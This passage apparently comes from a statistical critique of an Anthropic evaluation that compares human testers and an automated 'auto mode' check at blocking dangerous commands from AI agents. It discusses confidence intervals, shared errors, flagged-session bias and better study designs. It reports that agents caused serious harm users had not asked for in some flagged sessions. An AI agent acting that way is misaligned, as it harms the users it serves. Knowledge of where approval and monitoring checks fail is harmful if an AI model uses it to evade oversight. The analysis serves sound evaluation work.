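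Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If the command's position was not chosen at random, testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Anthropic does not give the number of testers in each group. If the later group had 100 testers, a rate of 5% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 11%.

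It is also unclear how well the testers represent ordinary users. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. But they had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and some may have reasoned that a destructive command could do no real damage there. The planted commands were blatant, so people would probably catch even fewer subtle ones.

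Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. This comparison uses only hit rates, but a difference in criterion alone can't plausibly explain so large a gap. If the testers refused 3% of safe commands overall, a check with their sensitivity would have to block about 67% of safe commands to catch 89% of the dangerous ones. One company in Anthropic's post reports that only about 10% of sessions included any block.

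The counts also show shared errors. Testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed (5%). The testers had not seen auto mode's decisions, so some commands were probably harder for both. A latent-class model that treated a user and the automated check as independent reviewers would therefore overestimate the accuracy of at least one of them.

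Anthropic's re-review of real sessions has a different weakness because it covered only sessions that the company's safety system had already flagged. A model graded flagged sessions from consenting users and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. If the system flagged 1% of all manual sessions and 3% of all auto-mode sessions, flagged sessions with serious harm would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, which reverses the order. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given the agent different work.

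The question about the testers would be easy to answer if the outside firm kept a record of every prompt. Among 300 safe prompts late in the sessions, we would expect nine refusals if the false-alarm rate were 3%, and one or two if it were 0.5%. Telling a higher criterion from skipped prompts is harder and would take roughly 3,500 safe prompts, because the rates to be distinguished, 0.5% and 0.9%, are close. In a new study, researchers could plant several dangerous commands and several odd but harmless ones at random points in each session. They could also randomise how many prompts the automated check handles before the user sees any, and use the same planted commands in every group, to find out whether the check changes how people judge the prompts that remain.
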